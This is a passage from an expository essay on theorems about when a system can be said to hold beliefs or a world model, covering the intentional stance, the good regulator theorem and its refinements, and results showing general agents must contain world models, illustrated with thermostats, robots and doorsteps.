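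*Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical version. The observer attributes to the system an environment and a definition of success. The observer may do this if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of success in that environment. Because the attributed environment represents what the system supposedly believes, it doesn't have to match the real one. An observer could therefore treat Alexander's robot, with the lens on, as acting rationally in a world where its camera shows true colours.

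This makes the stance very permissive. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic behaviour, there is some attributed environment in which it is the single best behaviour. One such environment makes success permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything else. For example, a heater that never switches off is perfectly rational if the observer attributes to it the belief that switching off would make success permanently impossible. So an observer who knows exactly how a system would respond to every possible input still can't rule out that it is an agent. To prefer one attribution to another, the observer needs another reason, such as simplicity.

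Another of their results is about systems that can't tell whether they have succeeded. Suppose one of four boxes contains a button, and a robot has to press it at least once but can't feel whether it has. After reaching into the first box, it should go on to the second, because either it has already pressed the button and nothing it does now matters, or the button is in another box. The robot should therefore act as though it had learned that the first box had no button, although it has sensed nothing.

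McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to an optimal system in this way, using the system's sensor readings and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The robot's attributed beliefs change from box to box even though its sensors give it no information, so a change in attributed beliefs is not evidence that a system perceives anything.

### Does success require a model?

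If almost any behaviour can be interpreted as rational, perhaps a system's success is a better guide to what it contains. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a successful controller must model what it controls. In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator responds with R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible.

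Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state of the system and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more likely outcome more often would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a given state only when this makes no difference to the outcome. Without that pointless variation, it gives one response to each state, so R = h(S) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because such a function exists.

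For the coin in a box, h could be "leave heads alone and turn tails over". The opposite rule, which always produces tails, also counts as a model because it gives the same low entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but say these are all unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title he has seen in mathematics. A regulator that just copied its input would count as a model, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) similarly notes that critics have found the original paper's definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose.

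Even an ordinary thermostat fits the theorem awkwardly. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses a thermostat as its main example, but that one measures changes in the outside temperature. Real ones usually measure the room, which their own heating affects. Conant and Ashby considered control based on such measurements primitive, because an error has to occur before the controller can respond. In their example, a cow's brain triggers more heat production if its blood cools, but when icy air blows past, nerves in the skin normally trigger it before the blood has cooled at all.

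Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator needs an internal model. Suppose a robot looks at a shelf of cups, the lights go out, and then somebody tells it which cup to fetch. The robot has to remember where every cup is if the request could be for any of them, but only where the red cup is if the request is always for that one.

The robot may also need to remember how sure it was. Suppose it earns one point for the right cup, loses three for a wrong one, and can decline. It should reach only if it is more than 75% sure, so it would lose points if its memory treated 60% and 90% alike. Wentworth proves that a robot that makes the best decisions while storing as little as possible must store exactly the probabilities of the different states, given what it saw. The proof assumes that information arrives in stages and that later requests are varied enough to make every difference in those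 probabilities matter.

In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) returned to minimising entropy, but allowed the regulator's information to be incomplete and the outcome to be partly random. Wentworth had not been sure that the theorem would hold in this case, because the best response to one reading can depend on the responses to others. Harwood shows that the theorem holds. Mixing two different distributions of outcomes never gives a lower entropy than both, so a regulator gains nothing by choosing at random between the responses that produce them. A good regulator gives one response to each reading, and the same response to any two readings that imply the same probabilities for the system's state.

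If a broken thermometer's readings are unrelated to the room's temperature, every reading implies the same probabilities for that temperature, so a good regulator would give the same command whatever the thermometer showed. A thermostat that keeps switching its heater on and off in response to random readings is not a good regulator, although it might have been one before the thermometer broke.

Harwood stresses that the theorem is about a regulator's behaviour and implies nothing about its internal structure. The function from inputs to responses may also be trivial, giving the same response to every input, and Goldberg's gripper would be a good regulator of this kind. A commenter objected that a room thermostat works without modelling or learning anything, and so falls outside the theorem.

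### What a thermostat can be right and wrong about

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, combine the idea of a regulator with Dennett's stance. Their theorem covers every successful regulator in a simple class of deterministic systems, including regulators with incomplete information. The "model" it attributes to each regulator is an interpretation that an observer can adopt.

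The observer chooses a good set, which contains every acceptable combination of the agent's internal state and the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty group of combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

In the heated room, for example, suppose it is 10 degrees outside and the thermostat has two internal states, "heat" and "rest", set by its latest reading. The good set is every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the room is between 18 and 22 degrees. One regulating set consists of "heat" with the room from 19 up to 20 degrees, and "rest" with the room from 20 up to 22. No step leads out of this set. In "heat", the room warms to between 21.1 and 22 degrees, and the thermostat changes to "rest". In "rest", the room cools to between 19 and 20.8 degrees, and the thermostat changes to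 "heat" if the room is now below 20.

The belief map pairs each internal state with the conditions that can accompany it in the regulating set. The observer interprets this thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 20 degrees when it is in "heat", and between 20 and 22 degrees when it is in "rest".

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can attribute beliefs to it that meet two conditions. Each belief must follow from the previous belief, the action and the new sensor reading, although the agent may forget details. The beliefs must also always imply that the goal is being met.

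Suppose the thermometer sticks at 20.3 degrees. The thermostat stays in "rest", so its attributed belief is still that the room is between 20 and 22 degrees. The reading doesn't contradict this, because a room in that range could easily cool to 20.3 while the thermostat rests. According to its attributed beliefs, the thermostat is meeting its goal, but the room is actually cooling towards 10 degrees.

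Virgo and colleagues allow for such cases by separating the actual environment from the one the agent's attributed beliefs are about. The thermostat still regulates the assumed environment, a room with a working thermometer, as well as it ever did. It no longer regulates the actual one. In the same way, an observer can interpret Alexander's robot as succeeding in a world without lenses. (Dretske and Millikan used a signal's function to explain what makes it wrong. Here, that depends on the observer's choice of interpretation.)

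A thermostat with more memory might expose the fault. If it stored the last reading exactly, its attributed belief would be that the room was at 20.3 degrees. With the heating off, a room at 20.3 cools to 19.27 by the next reading, so a second reading of 20.3 would be impossible according to its attributed beliefs. This amounts to the residual test from the previous section, which a replayed recording can pass.

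Because the theorem covers every good regulator, it also covers objects that obviously know nothing, such as a doorstop, an example from Virgo and colleagues. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. However complicated that belief is, it amounts to assuming that things are fine now and will stay that way.

A detective is at the opposite extreme from a doorstop. Detectives look for clues, question witnesses and rule out suspects, so the beliefs we attribute to them change with what they find and reflect what they know about the case. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, and leave a full account of the difference to later work. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling experiment may offer one way to measure the difference. Scrambling the connection between the evidence and the crime would ruin a detective's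 investigation, but the same test wouldn't affect a doorstop because it has no evidence to scramble.

The heater on a timer lies between these extremes. In mild weather, the room is always at about 19 degrees when the heater is in its "heat" state, so the beliefs attributed to it are true. These beliefs keep changing, but only on the timer's schedule.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A doorstop needs only a trivial model because it has only one function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can achieve many different goals, including ones that require several steps in order. It proves that anyone who sees which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out how its environment responds to actions.

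Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure lets the robot choose between two goals, opening the door on at most k of its next ten pushes or on more than k. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. An ideal robot picks the likelier outcome, which is "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. From the switch at 7, the researcher can infer that about 70% of pushes succeed, even if that number isn't written anywhere in the robot's program.

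If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the researcher's estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so an agent with a δ of 0.1 has at least 90% of the best possible chance of achieving each goal. For the sticky door, such an agent would reveal P to within about 7 percentage points if n is 100, and about 2 if n is 1,000. Even with a δ of 0.9, an agent with an n of 1,000 would reveal P to within about 6.5 points.

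The assumptions exclude the doorstop and the thermostat. The agent must have at least two actions and do reasonably well at a wide range of goals, some with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent's choices put no useful limit on the probabilities, so it doesn't need a model in this sense. The environment must also have a finite number of states, follow fixed rules, and allow the agent to get from any state to any other.

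They also assume that the agent always observes the true state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. However, its choices then reveal the probabilities less accurately, and the proof requires δ below one half.

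In these results, the researcher extracts the model by giving the agent different goals and comparing its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they are in. They have to work this out from experience, so any model they have must be in their memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses a similar question for agents that act under uncertainty. Older results showed that an optimal controller can work from beliefs about a hidden state, but not that it has to.

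The model in Richens and colleagues' theorem describes how actions change the world, not what state the world is in now. A general agent whose camera froze would still have this model. It would know that pushing a sticky door works 70% of the time, but it might not know whether the door was in front of it.

Unlike Alexander's robot, an agent with a model might use it to find another way of achieving its goal, such as feeling for the door. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the agent first has to notice that the camera has frozen. Similarly, an agent with an inverting lens over its camera would still know what lasers do to blue objects, but it would fire at yellow ones unless it worked out that the lens had inverted the colours.
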